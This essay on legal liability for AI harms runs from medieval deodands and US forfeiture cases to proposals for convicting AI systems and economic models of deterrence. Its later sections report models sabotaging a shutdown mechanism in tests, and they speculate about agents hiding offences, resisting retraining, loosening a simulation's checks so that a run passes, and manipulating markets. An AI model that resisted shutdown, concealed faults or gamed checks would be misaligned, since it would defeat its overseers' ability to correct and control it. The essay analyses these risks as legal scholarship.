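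The best argument on the other side is Campbell's point about manslaughter, that when a manager's gross negligence had killed someone, a deodand let the manager off at the company's expense. But it is doubtful that juries would have accused managers without deodands. The Harrow jury strongly blamed the directors, but the only person it accused of a crime was the dead driver.

### Guilty property in American courts

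American law allows the government to bring a civil case against property used in an offence. In *The Palmyra* (1827), which concerned an armed ship seized for alleged piracy, the Supreme Court ruled that the government did not first have to convict the owner of a crime. Justice Story wrote that the law treated the thing itself as the offender, so the case against the ship did not depend on any case against a person.

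In *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing Co.* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld the forfeiture of a yacht whose owner was not accused of wrongdoing. The owner, a leasing company, had leased out the yacht, and the authorities in Puerto Rico seized it without warning the company after finding marijuana on board. The Court held that the authorities could seize the yacht without a prior hearing. It suggested that the Constitution might protect an owner who had done everything reasonable to prevent the illegal use, but the company had not shown that it had done so.

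In *Austin v. United States* (1993), the government sought forfeiture of the mobile home and car body shop of a man who had pleaded guilty to a cocaine offence. The Court decided that such a forfeiture was at least partly a punishment, so the constitutional ban on excessive fines applied to it. It left the lower courts to decide when a forfeiture is excessive.

In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), the Supreme Court again ruled against the owner, by five votes to four. Tina Bennis owned a car jointly with her husband, who used it to have sex with a prostitute. Michigan took the car as a public nuisance. The Court decided that the state owed her nothing for her share, even though she had not known what he was doing.

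Under the Civil Asset Forfeiture Reform Act of 2000, owners in most federal cases can now keep their property by proving that they did not know about its illegal use, or that they did all they reasonably could to stop it once they found out. The Act does not bind the states, so it would not have helped Bennis.

### Does forfeiture descend from the deodand?

Judges and scholars have often traced American forfeiture back to the deodand. Alexander and colleagues cite a 1929 article by Morris Cohn, which suggests that the deodand may be the origin of in rem actions generally. In *Calero-Toledo*, the Supreme Court also began its history of forfeiture with the deodand, but it listed two other English origins: the forfeiture of a convicted felon's goods, and statutes that let the Crown take ships and cargoes involved in breaking customs and trade laws. The Court said that deodands had never become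 part of American common law, but Hockstad (2023), in *Religious Reformation and the Law of Unnatural Death in England*, writes that they did persist there.

The customs statutes look like a closer ancestor of the American forfeiture laws than the deodand does. Both sets of laws required someone to have broken a rule, whereas a deodand required only a death. The yacht in *Calero-Toledo*, for example, had hurt nobody. American judges mainly used the deodand as a respectable precedent for ignoring the owner's innocence.

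The deodand may not be a good precedent for treating things as guilty. Alexander and colleagues say that medieval people sometimes believed evil spirits inhabited the objects. Kirton-Darling doubts that juries were declaring things evil, and points out that a deodand was never charged with anything, unlike the animals tried on the Continent, and that an ox that gored someone was not put to death. Hockstad discusses a possible Anglo-Saxon forerunner, noxal surrender, in which the owner gave the thing to the victim's relatives to prevent a revenge killing. If deodands came from this practice, they began as a settlement between the owner and the victim's relatives.

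If the thing is the offender, the owner's innocence is irrelevant, as it was for the leasing company. If forfeiture is a penalty on the owner, a court can ask whether the owner deserved it and whether it is too large. In *Austin*, the Court moved towards the second view because it thought that even the fiction of guilty property rested on the idea that the owner had been negligent.

### What the owner pays

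Although the thing was spoken of as guilty, a deodand was a charge that the owner paid without proof of fault, up to the value of the thing. That value was unrelated to the harm. The deodand for Bonefaunt's stair was 6d, while the one for the earl of Lincoln's horse was 40 marks, more than a thousand times as much, though under the usual rule each had caused one death.

Suppose a £5,000 robot starts a fire that does £2 million of damage, and a £2 million machine breaks a £5,000 window. Forfeiture costs the first owner 0.25% of the harm and the second owner 400 times the harm. If each accident has a one percent chance of happening in a given year, the first owner's expected loss from forfeiture is only £50, so he will not pay for a £2,000 safety check even though it could prevent an expected £20,000 of damage. The second owner has a reason to spend up to £20,000 to prevent an expected £50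 of damage, or to stop using the machine, as the medieval boatbuilders were said to have done. *Austin* might help the second owner but would not help the first owner's victims.

The railway sums were low for the number of deaths. The Spectator estimated in 1851 that an engine was worth at least £1,200 and a carriage about £300. At those prices, the engine and three carriages at Sonning would have been worth roughly £2,100, or £233 for each of the nine deaths. The juries asked for about £122 per death. Families in Scotland could already sue, and the Lord Advocate told the Commons that he had recently advised a railway to settle with one family by paying £1,000 to the children and a large sum to the widow.

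The same *Spectator* article expressed doubt that any penalty a jury was likely to impose would make railways safer. It argued that crashes already destroyed hundreds or thousands of pounds' worth of the companies' own property, yet companies still allowed them because they noticed the wages they saved more than the occasional loss. Each shareholder would bear only a fraction of any fine. The article called for Parliament to create a special court that could send a director or two to a penal colony.

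### A deodand for algorithms

According to TechRadar's *A Medieval law could stop the internet from ruining your life*, Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, proposed reviving the deodand at a conference in New York. She worried that several automated systems might accidentally combine to ruin someone's credit or put them under surveillance, and that each company would then claim the technology was too complex for anyone to be responsible. Under her proposal, the owners would pay a fine equal to the value of their algorithms.

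The proposal is attractive because a deodand required proof only that the thing had caused the harm, and a victim may be able to show that about a system without being able to show who was careless. TechRadar's main objection is that nobody knows how to calculate the value of an algorithm. The figure might be what the developer spent on it, what a buyer would pay or what it earns, and these could differ enormously. Whoever chose the figure could excuse or punish the owner by setting it low or high, as medieval juries could.

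A further problem is that forfeiture can reach every part of a combined system, including parts that worked perfectly. In the deodand debate of February 1845, the Lord Chancellor cited a case in which a man was thrown from an overturned cart and run over by a passing hay waggon. The cart, the waggon, the hay and both sets of horses were all forfeited. If a credit-scoring program, a fraud detector and a customer database together led a bank to refuse someone a mortgage, the same approach would take the value of all three.

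Capping liability at the system's market value causes trouble here too. A model that its developer gives away may have a market value close to zero whatever harm it does, while a leading company's main model could be worth billions and make one small mistake. Making owners liable for the harm itself, without proof of fault, would keep the part of Crawford's idea that helps victims. Victims would still have to prove which system caused the harm, but nobody would have to value an algorithm, and the money would go to them, whereas a traditional deodand went to the Crown or the lord of the manor.

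## Arguments for and against punishing a machine

An owner paid a deodand whether or not anyone believed the cart or engine was guilty. Some legal scholars would go further and let a court convict an AI system of a crime in its own right. Their opponents reply that a machine cannot deserve punishment, or that punishing it would help the people behind it escape punishment themselves.

*Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) describes an art project called Random Darknet Shopper, whose program received $100 in bitcoin each week to spend in an online market. The program bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, and in 2015 Swiss police seized it and its purchases. They later returned everything except the Ecstasy. Nobody needed to treat the program as a criminal, because people had supplied the money and displayed the purchases. A program built to buy supplies for student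 rooms would be a harder case if it learned, in a way nobody could reasonably have foreseen, to buy illegal drugs.

### The case for convicting a machine

*The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (Hallevy, 2010) proposes three models of criminal liability. Under the perpetration-via-another model, a person who uses an AI system to commit a crime is liable, much like an adult who sends a five-year-old to deliver drugs. Under the natural-probable-consequence model, programmers and users are liable for a crime they did not plan but should have foreseen. Under the direct liability model, the AI system itself is liable. Most crimes have an external element, such as causing a death, and an internal one, such as intending to cause it. Hallevy argues that any entity that satisfies both can be guilty, whether human, company or AI system. Hallevy's *I, Robot- I, Criminal* attributes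 most of the public's fear of AI robots to a belief that the law does not apply to them.

Whether a machine can satisfy the mental element of a crime depends on what words such as "intend" mean. A self-driving car might satisfy it if these words describe a pattern of behaviour, but probably not if they require awareness. Even if a machine satisfied every element, a court would still need a reason to convict it, such as deterring or condemning crime.

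Hu (2019), in *Robot Criminals*, justifies punishment as condemnation and would apply it to fewer machines. A robot would qualify only if it can make significant moral decisions, can communicate them to people, and is permitted to act without immediate human supervision. Hu (2018), in *Robot Criminal Liability Revisited*, gives the example of a robot doctor that does not resuscitate a dying patient, against his wishes and his family's, after calculating that resuscitation would give him only a 0.1% chance of living another week. Hu argues that labelling such a robot a criminal would censure the wrong and ease the emotional harm to victims. She also argues that robot liability might help to identify guilty humans and encourage people who deal with robots to police themselves.

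Hu's conditions are harder to apply than they look. A language model can produce a fluent justification for almost any decision, and the justification may not match the computation behind it, so a court might condemn a reason that played no part in the decision. The supervision condition also depends on human decisions. If a robot doctor had permission to act alone, somebody at the hospital gave it that permission, and somebody decided how much weight it should give to a week of life.

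### What victims might gain

In *Revenge against Robots*, Mulligan (2018) bases her argument on what victims want. She imagines a society in which a generous fund pays an injured pedestrian quickly and in full, while the driver walks away and perhaps never thinks about the accident again. The pedestrian might still feel frustrated. Mulligan thinks the pedestrian lacks satisfaction, meaning the restoration of the victim's standing in relation to the wrongdoer. Revenge is one way to get it, and an apology or a public judgment may be another.

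Mulligan thinks that anger at a robot that causes an injury can be rational. Her example is a gardening robot that learns from experience and starts breaking windows instead of pruning bushes. Other robots of the same type do not do this, and the programmers cannot explain it. She concludes that the robot is the proximate cause of the damage (the cause that the law treats as close enough to the harm to justify liability), so blaming it is no more confused than blaming a dog for biting the postman.

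Mulligan does not think she has to prove that the robot is morally guilty. If free will just means doing what one intended without outside force, a robot may be as blameworthy as a human. If it means something more, the robot may be like a rock, which deserves neither good treatment nor bad. In both cases, its moral status gives a court no reason to spare it. Her preferred remedy is noxal surrender, in which the owner hands the robot over to the victim, who may keep it or smash it. If losing the robot would be too hard on the owner, she suggests reviewing its code or erasing some of its memory so that it has to learn again.

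The gardening robot is a convenient example because its fault comes from its own experience rather than from weights it shares with other machines. Mulligan accepts that when many similar devices make the same error, a victim might reasonably blame the developer.

The psychological studies Mulligan cites also raise problems for her argument. In one, revenge satisfied people when the offender recognised that it was a response to the earlier wrong. Another found that revenge can keep people thinking about the offender when they would otherwise have moved on. Because a robot may be unable to show that it recognises its wrong, Mulligan wants an authority or the public to recognise the punishment formally. But the recognition may then be what helps the victim, rather than the punishment, and a court could provide it by ruling against the manufacturer.

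Lemley and Casey consider punishment for catharsis wasteful, though they do not deny that it may help victims. They worry that jurors will want to punish a robot even after the company has paid for all the harm, and that the extra penalty will lead to worse decisions about safety. They would therefore stop jurors from deciding some remedies or limit what jurors may order. Whether punishment is wasteful depends on what it destroys. Smashing a faulty garden robot wastes little, but deleting a medical model to comfort one victim could harm many patients.

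### The retribution gap

The legal philosopher John Danaher described a related problem in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016). When something terrible happens, people want to punish whoever caused it. As robots do more, they will cause more harm, but a robot is not a fitting target for this kind of blame. Its manufacturer and programmers may not be fitting targets either, if they could not have foreseen the harm. Danaher calls this mismatch between the desire to punish and the lack of a fitting target a retribution gap. Gless, Silverman and Weigend likewise expect that when a self-driving car injures or kills someone, there will be a public outcry and a demand to settle who is responsible.

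Punishing the machine would not close the gap as Danaher defines it, because the machine still would not deserve the punishment. But it might make people less angry and so less likely to scapegoat a human, which is one of the dangers that concerns Danaher. A robot that feels nothing is a better scapegoat than a blameless junior engineer. This argument assumes that the public would accept the robot as a substitute and that investigators have already cleared the humans. If a manager ignored a warning, the manager deserves blame, and punishing the robot could help to hide that.

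Danaher also sees the gap as an opportunity for people who want the law to give up retribution. They could argue that the wish to punish is real but that courts should not always act on it. Abbott and Sarch make a similar point, citing the philosopher David Lewis, who thought that giving in to a population that unjustly demands blood might be prudent but would still be unjust.

### Abbott and Sarch's argument, step by step

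Abbott and Sarch reject punishing AI, after building a careful case for it. They think punishment is justified only if it does enough good, respects limits such as the rule against punishing anyone more than they deserve, and is better than the alternatives.

Abbott and Sarch argue that criminal law has a gap. Suppose two expert programmers each write code for a self-driving car, and the two pieces interact so that the car deliberately drives at people in striped shirts. If neither programmer could reasonably have foreseen this, neither is a criminal. Abbott and Sarch call this a Hard AI Crime. The term also covers cases in which too many people contributed for a court to sort out who did what, or in which each person's lapse was too small to count as a crime.

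A sceptic could say that investigators will always find a careless human if they look hard enough. Abbott and Sarch answer that the law would then have to criminalise momentary inattention and let the police search companies for it. That is a good answer, but the gap in human liability is still narrow. If hackers use an AI system to steal money and it unexpectedly shuts down a power grid, lawmakers could hold them responsible for the shutdown by extending the rule that makes a burglar guilty of murder when a startled householder dies of a heart attack. Abbott and Sarch also acknowledged in 2019 that there had been no high-profile Hard AI Crimes.

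They next argue that punishing AI could deter harm. They doubt that AI systems themselves would respond, though this is less certain for today's agents, so they rely on the effect on developers, owners and users, who would lose a valuable system. In some of the cases they have in mind, several small lapses combined to cause the harm, and the threat might make people more careful. In others, nobody acted unreasonably, so it is unclear what people would do differently. They might test more than a reasonable person would, or not build the system at all. Civil liability for the harm could have the same effects without a criminal trial.

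Abbott and Sarch also expect punishment to have expressive benefits. A conviction could reassure victims that their rights matter, and people who see robots as blameworthy might lose respect for a legal system that never condemns them. But a conviction could suggest that an AI system is an actor on a par with humans. Whether the benefits outweigh this risk depends on how the public would understand the conviction, which philosophers cannot determine by reasoning alone.

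They then ask whether punishment would exceed the machine's culpability. They think this limit does not protect AI systems, because such systems have no feelings or interests and so nobody can treat them unfairly. A separate objection is that criminal law is meant for beings capable of culpability, and a machine may not be one. Abbott and Sarch offer three ways round it:

- A court could attribute a human's guilty mind to the AI system, as it attributes an employee's to a company. In a Hard AI Crime, however, no human has a guilty mind to attribute.
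- Lawmakers could create strict liability offences, which require no guilty mind. They would also have to deal with the rule that a crime needs a voluntary act, and convicting without fault would weaken the condemnation that was supposed to justify the conviction.
- Courts could define intent and knowledge for machines by their behaviour. A car would intend to hit a pedestrian if it monitored its surroundings for ways to make a collision more likely and adjusted its driving accordingly.

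The behavioural test is the most promising for Hard AI Crime, since it does not need a guilty human. Abbott and Sarch connect it to a legal idea that conduct is culpable when it shows insufficient regard for other people's protected interests. On this view, a system that could take account of human safety and legal requirements, but acted as if they hardly mattered, could be culpable without being conscious. They admit that the expert evidence courts would need could be prohibitively difficult or expensive to obtain. The test can also be hard to apply. Suppose a self-driving car hits pedestrians because it is trying to reduce shadows on the road, which happens to improve its driving scores. Abbott and Sarch suspect that it hits them intentionally, as a means to its goal, but do not claim to have settled the matter.

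If an AI system has no interests, it is also doubtful that anyone can punish it. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart defined punishment as involving pain or other consequences "normally considered unpleasant". Abbott and Sarch reply that a prisoner who wants to be in prison is still being punished. They also suggest that a machine might have interests in the thin sense that a plant has an interest in water, because the machine has functions that can go well or badly. But a toaster also has functions, and few people would call unplugging it punishment. Their safer reply is that a court could convict an AI system without punishing it, and then impose the sentence on a person who had accepted responsibility for the system.

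A court could not convict an AI system unless the system had some kind of legal personality. One fear is that this would lead to "rights creep", in which a status that starts with few or no rights gradually acquires more. American corporations, for example, long had a limited set of rights, which the Supreme Court has since expanded. For AI this is a prediction, and lawmakers could try to prevent it by giving AI systems only duties, but the corporate example shows that courts may later add rights that lawmakers did not plan.

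They would instead give each AI system a Responsible Person. For a commercial product, this would by default be the manufacturer or supplier. For other systems, it would be the owner, developer or user, in that order. The Responsible Person would have legal duties of care and supervision and could face criminal penalties for carelessly breaching them. If no suitable person could be held responsible, an insurance fund could pay victims, as a tax on vaccines in the United States pays for rare injuries.

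This alternative does not entirely fill the gap Abbott and Sarch started with, which is harm for which no human is at fault. If the Responsible Person was negligent, a human was at fault and the case falls outside that gap. A court could convict a Responsible Person who was not negligent only under strict liability, about which Abbott and Sarch have "serious reservations". They instead show that the remaining cases are too rare to justify rebuilding criminal law and that compensation can deal with most of the damage. That is enough to support their conclusion as long as such cases remain rare.

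Punishment in Hart's sense requires an offence and a conviction. Most of the objections to convicting machines do not apply to a regulator's order to delete or retrain a model, because the order need not treat the model as guilty.

### How far the corporate analogy goes

Hallevy, Hu, and Abbott and Sarch all compare AI systems with corporations. A corporation has no body or feelings either, but American courts have convicted corporations of federal crimes for more than a century. Suppose a factory's employees report that its waste is seeping into a town's drinking water, and the company changes nothing. Through its procedures for gathering information and making decisions, the company has shown insufficient regard for the town, even if no single employee is clearly to blame. Hu thinks a robot's moral algorithms serve a similar function to those procedures.

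The analogy with corporations shows that criminal law can convict something without a mind of its own, but it gives less support to the claim that convicting an AI system would be useful. A convicted corporation has money to pay a fine, and its managers can read the judgment, fear for their jobs and change the procedures. An AI system usually has no money, and its developer has to make the changes. Abbott and Sarch also point out that a court can use the mental states of the people who make up a corporation, but may not have such mental states readily available for an AI system.

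Punishing a corporation or an AI system can hurt innocent people. A fine on a corporation reduces the value of its shares, and destroying an AI system may ruin an owner who did nothing wrong. Abbott and Sarch reply that imprisoning a parent also hurts the children, so the problem is not unique to machines. They recommend reprogramming over destruction because it is less likely to harm bystanders.

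### Personhood as a liability shield

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017) that legal personhood for machines would shield people from liability. If a robot is a legal person, its owner can argue that the robot made the contract or caused the injury, so the victim should sue the robot. If the robot owns nothing, the victim can win the case and receive no money, while the owner keeps the profits from the robot's work.

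Their example from existing law is the International Tin Council, which governments created to support the price of tin. It ran out of money in 1985, and English courts held that the member governments did not have to pay its debts because it was legally separate from them. An owner could use a robot with legal personhood to avoid liability in the same way, perhaps at much lower cost.

Companies already offer some of this protection, since shareholders are not normally liable for a company's debts. But courts can sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and make the people behind a company pay if they have abused it. Bryson and her colleagues' argument is therefore strongest against granting an AI personhood without money or a way to hold its owner liable, and weaker against a status that only imposes duties on the AI and leaves everyone else's liability unchanged. Even with that status, an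 owner might tell a jury or the press that the AI had already been identified as the guilty party.

Hu's answer is that convicting a robot should not absolve its manufacturer, trainers or owner. A court can sanction both, as the judges at Bondy did in 1317 when they fined the horse's owner and hanged a model of the horse. Making this work for AI would require several safeguards:

- The law would have to say that a finding against the system is no defence for a person and does not reduce what that person owes.
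- Investigators would have to examine the human decisions before anyone destroyed the system, because its weights and records may be the best evidence of what the developer knew.
- Someone would need the means to pay. Abbott and Sarch suggest making a financially responsible party or a compensation fund a condition of operating the system.
- If a company had to name a responsible individual, it should be a senior executive. Otherwise, as Abbott and Sarch warn, the company could set up a junior employee as the "fall guy".

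With these safeguards, convicting the machine would largely stop shielding the people behind it from liability, but much of the reason for convicting it would also disappear. Those people would already be financially liable and accountable for their conduct, and a regulator could still shut the system down, so a conviction would add only its message to the victim and the public.

### Legislation on AI personhood

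Lawmakers have mostly moved away from personhood for AI. In 2017 a European Parliament report asked the European Commission to consider "electronic personality" for robots as one way to deal with the damage they cause. According to Abbott and Sarch, more than 150 experts signed an open letter calling legal personality for robots inappropriate. In 2020 the Parliament took the position that AI systems have no legal personality.

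By 2026 at least three American states had ruled out legal personhood for AI by statute. Idaho's 2022 law denies personhood to AI, along with animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah barred government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by declaring AI systems non-sentient and placing responsibility for their harms on people and companies.

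Laws like these prevent a state court from treating an AI system as a defendant, but not from ordering the owner to delete it. Denying personhood removes one possible shield against liability, but it leaves the gap that Abbott and Sarch describe, in which nobody is liable for a harm that nobody could have foreseen.

A company might also offer a way around laws that ban AI personhood. Abbott and Sarch cite the legal scholar Shawn Bayern, who argues that American law already allows a limited liability company with no human members, and that an AI system could direct such a company. The ban might not apply because the company would be the legal person.

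### If the system can be wronged

Mulligan assumes that the machine feels nothing, and so do Abbott and Sarch. But Abbott and Sarch say the case would be different if AI systems were conscious, could feel pleasure and pain, or had other morally important interests. A court could then wrong a system by deleting it just to comfort a victim or frighten its owner, as it would wrong an innocent person by imprisoning them to deter others. Lemley and Casey think the law might one day give some robots a right not to be shut down without due process.

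Evidence that a system understood what it was doing and cared about the result might support a conviction, but it might also suggest that the system has interests a court should respect. This makes it risky to argue that a machine is guilty. As long as it is uncertain whether a system has such interests, a reversible shutdown is safer than deletion.

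## Economic models of deterring a machine

Economists can study deterrence without deciding whether an offender deserves blame. In 1968 Gary Becker treated crime as a choice that people make by comparing costs and benefits. A rational offender multiplies the probability of detection by the penalty and compares the result, the expected penalty, with the gain from the offence. The offence is not worth committing if

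probability of detection × penalty > gain

Suppose an offence yields a gain of £100,000 and the authorities detect one offence in four. To deter it, the penalty must exceed £400,000, because a 25% chance of losing £400,000 exactly cancels the gain. This assumes that an offender who is caught keeps the gain. If the court also takes the gain back, an extra penalty of just over £300,000 is enough. Taking back the gain alone leaves an expected profit of £75,000, so, as Lemley and Casey point out, that remedy deters fully only if the authorities catch every offence.

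Under the formula, a government could catch fewer offenders and punish them more severely. If detection fell to 1%, a penalty above 10,000 would have the same effect. Many people would find this unfair. A 10% chance of ten years in prison has the same expected length as a guaranteed one-year sentence, but a few unlucky offenders serve all of the prison time. Lemley and Casey think the approach may suit robots better, since a program can do the multiplication more reliably than a person and people are unlikely to feel sorry for an unlucky robot.

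### A trading agent that manipulates the market

Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *‘Hard AI Crime’*, propose applying Becker's approach to AI agents themselves. They focus on the hard AI crimes that Abbott and Sarch described, for which no human is criminally responsible. Their main example is an agent whose only goal is to maximise trading profits. It discovers spoofing, which means placing large orders with the intention of cancelling them, so that other traders misjudge demand. Nobody told it to do this or could reasonably have foreseen it. They contrast this with the "flash crash" of 2010, which they blame on spoofing by Navinder Sarao, a trader in Britain who was criminally responsible because his software followed his strategy.

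The agent's intention matters because placing and cancelling orders is normally legal. As in Abbott and Sarch's behavioural test, choosing spoofing as a means to profit is enough to establish intention. An agent that chooses its means can also choose different ones when the costs change. The example is plausible. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by David Byrd on trading agents that, without being asked, developed "pump-and-dump" strategies, driving up a price in order to sell.

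Economists often assume a perfectly rational person, *homo economicus*, who hardly exists in real life. Nerantzi and Sartor think a machine could come closer to this ideal, and call such a machine *machina economica*. It predicts the results of its possible actions, scores them all on one scale, has money as one of its goals, and picks the action with the highest expected score. They call the purely selfish version, which considers only its user's interests, *machina economicissima*.

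In their example, lawful trading is worth 2 to the agent. Manipulation is worth 10 if undetected and 8 if detected, because detection harms the user's reputation. With a 20% chance of detection, manipulation has an expected value of (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 8) = 9.6, so the agent manipulates the market. A sanction of 100 lowers the value of detected manipulation from 8 to −92. The expected value of manipulation falls to (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × −92) = −10.4, so the agent trades lawfully.

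A much smaller sanction would have been enough. Manipulation yields 7.6 more than lawful trading, so at a 20% detection rate any sanction above 38 would make lawful trading the better choice. Nerantzi and Sartor want the sanction for a crime to exceed the offender's benefit, since the aim is to stop the conduct altogether. Civil damages can be lower. If a factory makes a useful product but also pollutes, the law may prefer that the owner pay for the damage and keep producing. Even for crimes, Nerantzi and Sartor oppose unlimited sanctions, because courts make mistakes and an agent may occasionally have a good reason to break a rule, such as an emergency.

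Nerantzi and Sartor place their scheme for deterring machines outside criminal law because a conviction requires culpability, which they think machines lack. In their scheme, a sanction is a disadvantage that the agent takes into account before acting, so nobody has to blame the agent afterwards. Critics of Becker's approach object that people don't calculate so carefully, and that it is wrong to treat a person merely as a means of deterring crime. Nerantzi and Sartor reply that neither objection applies to a machine that is built to calculate and has no moral rights. A separate system would also leave the criminal law for humans as it is, so prosecutors could still charge a guilty developer or user.

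The money comes from people, even though the scheme aims to deter machines "alone". A sanction deters the selfish agent only because its user would lose by it, and Nerantzi and Sartor accept that users might have to pay. Unlike an ordinary fine, the scheme makes the agent apply the threat to every trade, including those its user never sees. This could be valuable, but someone has to build it into the agent. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt warns that developers and users may not want agents that give up profitable opportunities to avoid sanctions.

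Building in the penalty is also harder than the example suggests. Nerantzi and Sartor acknowledged in 2024 that machines of this kind were still rare and mostly in laboratories. The agents that companies now use are mostly built on language models, which have no list of scores where an engineer could enter −100. According to Arbel and colleagues, the goals of these agents emerge from training data, rewards, instructions and circumstances, and no human fully controls the result. A developer can tell such an agent about a fine but can't be sure how much that will change its behavior.

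### When the penalty is shutdown

The penalty for the earlier offence, which had a gain of 100 and a 25% chance of detection, could be an order to shut the model down. If the model places no value on continuing to run, its expected loss is zero, even if the authorities catch every offence. Lemley and Casey similarly argue that no fine, however large, will deter a robot that is indifferent to money.

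The same order can deter the model's owner even though it does not deter the model. If the model is worth 500, the owner's expected loss is 25% of 500, or 125, which is more than the gain of 100. The order would not deter the owner of a model worth 300, whose expected loss is only 75, or an owner who could quietly restart the model from a backup.

This calculation also assumes that the owner decides whether the offence happens, which is not true of a hard AI crime. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 10% chance that the model will manipulate the market by itself. If it does, the owner gains 100 and faces an expected loss of 125, a net loss of 25. The owner will therefore spend no more than 10% of 25, or 2.5, on tests to prevent it. This gives owners little reason to look for offences they consider unlikely. A larger penalty would help, but a shutdown, like a deodand, cannot cost the owner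 more than the thing is worth.

Companies may not behave like a single rational owner. Lemley and Casey note that programmers are not economists and may resent interference from the legal department, and that a company's divisions have different financial incentives. Customers may also influence a company more than courts do. A car that would sacrifice its driver to save a pedestrian might sell so badly that the lost sales would far exceed any legal liability.

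All the figures in these examples are invented. An economic model like this can prove that certain threats fail on given assumptions, such as the threat of shutdown against a system with nothing to lose from it. It can also show which facts matter most. If the AI model is worth 500 and the gain is 100, the order deters the owner at a detection rate of 21% but not at 19%. Only observation can supply the real rate, and Lemley and Casey think it will be especially hard to estimate for new technology, partly because companies may hide what their robots do. The size of the penalty is also uncertain, since scholars struggle to predict what juries will award even when the defendant is human.

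### Deterring the machine itself

A penalty can deter the machine itself, as opposed to its owner, only under three conditions:

- It knows the rule and has some idea of the penalty and the chance of detection.
- It gives the penalty weight, because the penalty would set back something it is pursuing.
- It persists, in whatever form it cares about, until the penalty arrives.

Knowledge of the penalty is probably the easiest condition for current agents to meet. Lemley and Casey thought in 2019 that programmers would have to encode the penalty in the algorithm. Arbel and colleagues think it is enough for an agent to learn of the penalty while it works, which a language model can do by reading a statute. Their online simulation lets users change the legal payoffs and watch language models respond. It shows that models can react to incentives described to them, but it does not test whether they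 would react to a real court order that might arrive a year later.

Whether a penalty deters a machine depends on the machine's goals. A parole algorithm might be built to reduce reoffending, and a surgical robot to make operations succeed. A fine won't affect either system's decisions until someone translates money into the terms it uses to make them. Shutdown can deter a wider range of systems because an agent that has stopped running can't finish its work. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An agent may therefore avoid shutdown while it has work left, even if survival is not itself one of its goals. But if a trading agent's task ends before the regulator acts, shutdown doesn't interfere with that task.

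Persistence is a problem for many systems. DeBardeleben points out that a language model often keeps nothing from one call to the next unless developers build a memory around it. He also separates predicting a consequence from bearing it. In his example, an agent that has to rescue a failing physics simulation could loosen the program's accuracy requirements so that the run finishes, even though this hides a real fault. A scientist who did that would risk their career. The agent may foresee the same damage to the project and still make the change, because its task is to get the run to finish. DeBardeleben concludes that the threat of liability has to work through the organisation, which should limit what the agent can do and have someone else check important changes before they take effect.

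Even an agent that met all three conditions could cause harm through incompetence. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) compares AI agents with employees and company directors, whom the law mostly tries to stop from putting their own interests first. But an AI customer service agent that gives a caller the wrong refund policy may have no interests at stake and may simply not know the answer, in which case threatening it would not help. Agents have become much more capable since Kolt wrote, so ignorance may cause fewer of their failures now, but penalties still can't prevent the failures it does cause.

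### The risk of a wish to survive

A machine would be easier to deter if it valued its money or its continued operation, but both goals carry risks. Kolt quotes Matthew Oliver's objection that a program that values its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else. Agency law, the law on people who act for others, exists largely to control such conflicts. A system that values its continued operation could be more dangerous, because it would have a reason to resist being switched off. DeBardeleben adds that such a system might hide its defects to keep its authority.

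It is hard to threaten an agent with shutdown without also giving it a reason to hide its offences or resist. Suppose an agent values its continued operation at 500 and would gain 100 from an offence. With a 25% chance of detection, its expected loss is 25% of 500, or 125, so it does not commit the offence. If it can reduce the chance of detection to 5%, its expected loss falls to 25, and it gains from the offence as long as hiding it involves a further loss of less than 75. An agent that can block the shutdown altogether has no expected loss. Making an agent value survival more would strengthen the threat, but would also give it more reason to conceal offences and resist shutdown.

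Some models resist shutdown although nobody designed them to value survival. Arbel and colleagues cite tests that Palisade Research published in July 2025, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. A court therefore can't assume that a model will stay passive when someone tries to carry out a shutdown order, though the tests don't show that the threat of shutdown would have made o3 obey the law.

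DeBardeleben accepts that threats might work on a future system with a lasting interest in its own operation or reputation. But the authorities would have to impose sanctions reliably without giving the system new reasons to evade control, which he calls a demanding condition. Kolt is also doubtful, because an operator may be reluctant to shut down an agent doing important work even if the agent does not resist.

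### Which copy bears the penalty?

A threat must also target what the agent acts to preserve. Suppose fifty copies of a model share one goal, and their future work contributes a total value of 500 toward it. Shutting down only the copy that committed the offence removes 10 of that value. With a 25% chance of detection, the expected loss is 2.5, far less than a gain of 100 from the offence. Shutting down all fifty copies raises the expected loss to 125, which exceeds the gain.

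If each copy's only goal is to complete its own task, shutting down the other forty-nine adds nothing to the threat and deprives their users of a service. Arbel and colleagues call goals of this kind indexical, just as someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro is not satisfied when a friend climbs it. As with the twins Anna and Betty, the right target depends on the copies' goals. Behaviour is an unreliable guide to those goals, because two copies may act alike while pursuing different ones.

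In Palisade's tests, models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the researchers told them that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. O3 also resisted less when told to let "the machine" be shut down than when told to let "yourself" be shut down. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that at least some models extend self-interested concern to their copies, but the models may just be sensitive to wording.

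Updates to a system raise a similar problem. By the time a court makes an order, the developer may have updated the weights, changed the instructions and cleared the memory. A threat to sanction the later version affects the earlier one only if the earlier one's goals depend on what happens to the later one. Retraining could be a strong threat to an agent trying to achieve its present goals, because a successor with different goals might abandon them. For the same reason, such an agent might resist retraining as strongly as deletion.

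### Giving AI systems assets to lose

To solve the problem of identity, Arbel and colleagues propose a legal entity called the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp". Like an ordinary company, it could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Humans would own it, and a public register would record who they were, but AI agents would run it.

The owner would give a managing agent a secure digital key. The manager could issue limited permissions to other agents, for example to inspect a network but not change it, or to spend up to $100. Banks and other businesses would check the permission before dealing with an agent, and the record would show who had authorised what. Anything an agent did with a valid permission would count as the A-corp's own act, so the A-corp could not escape liability by claiming that a short-lived copy had exceeded its authority.

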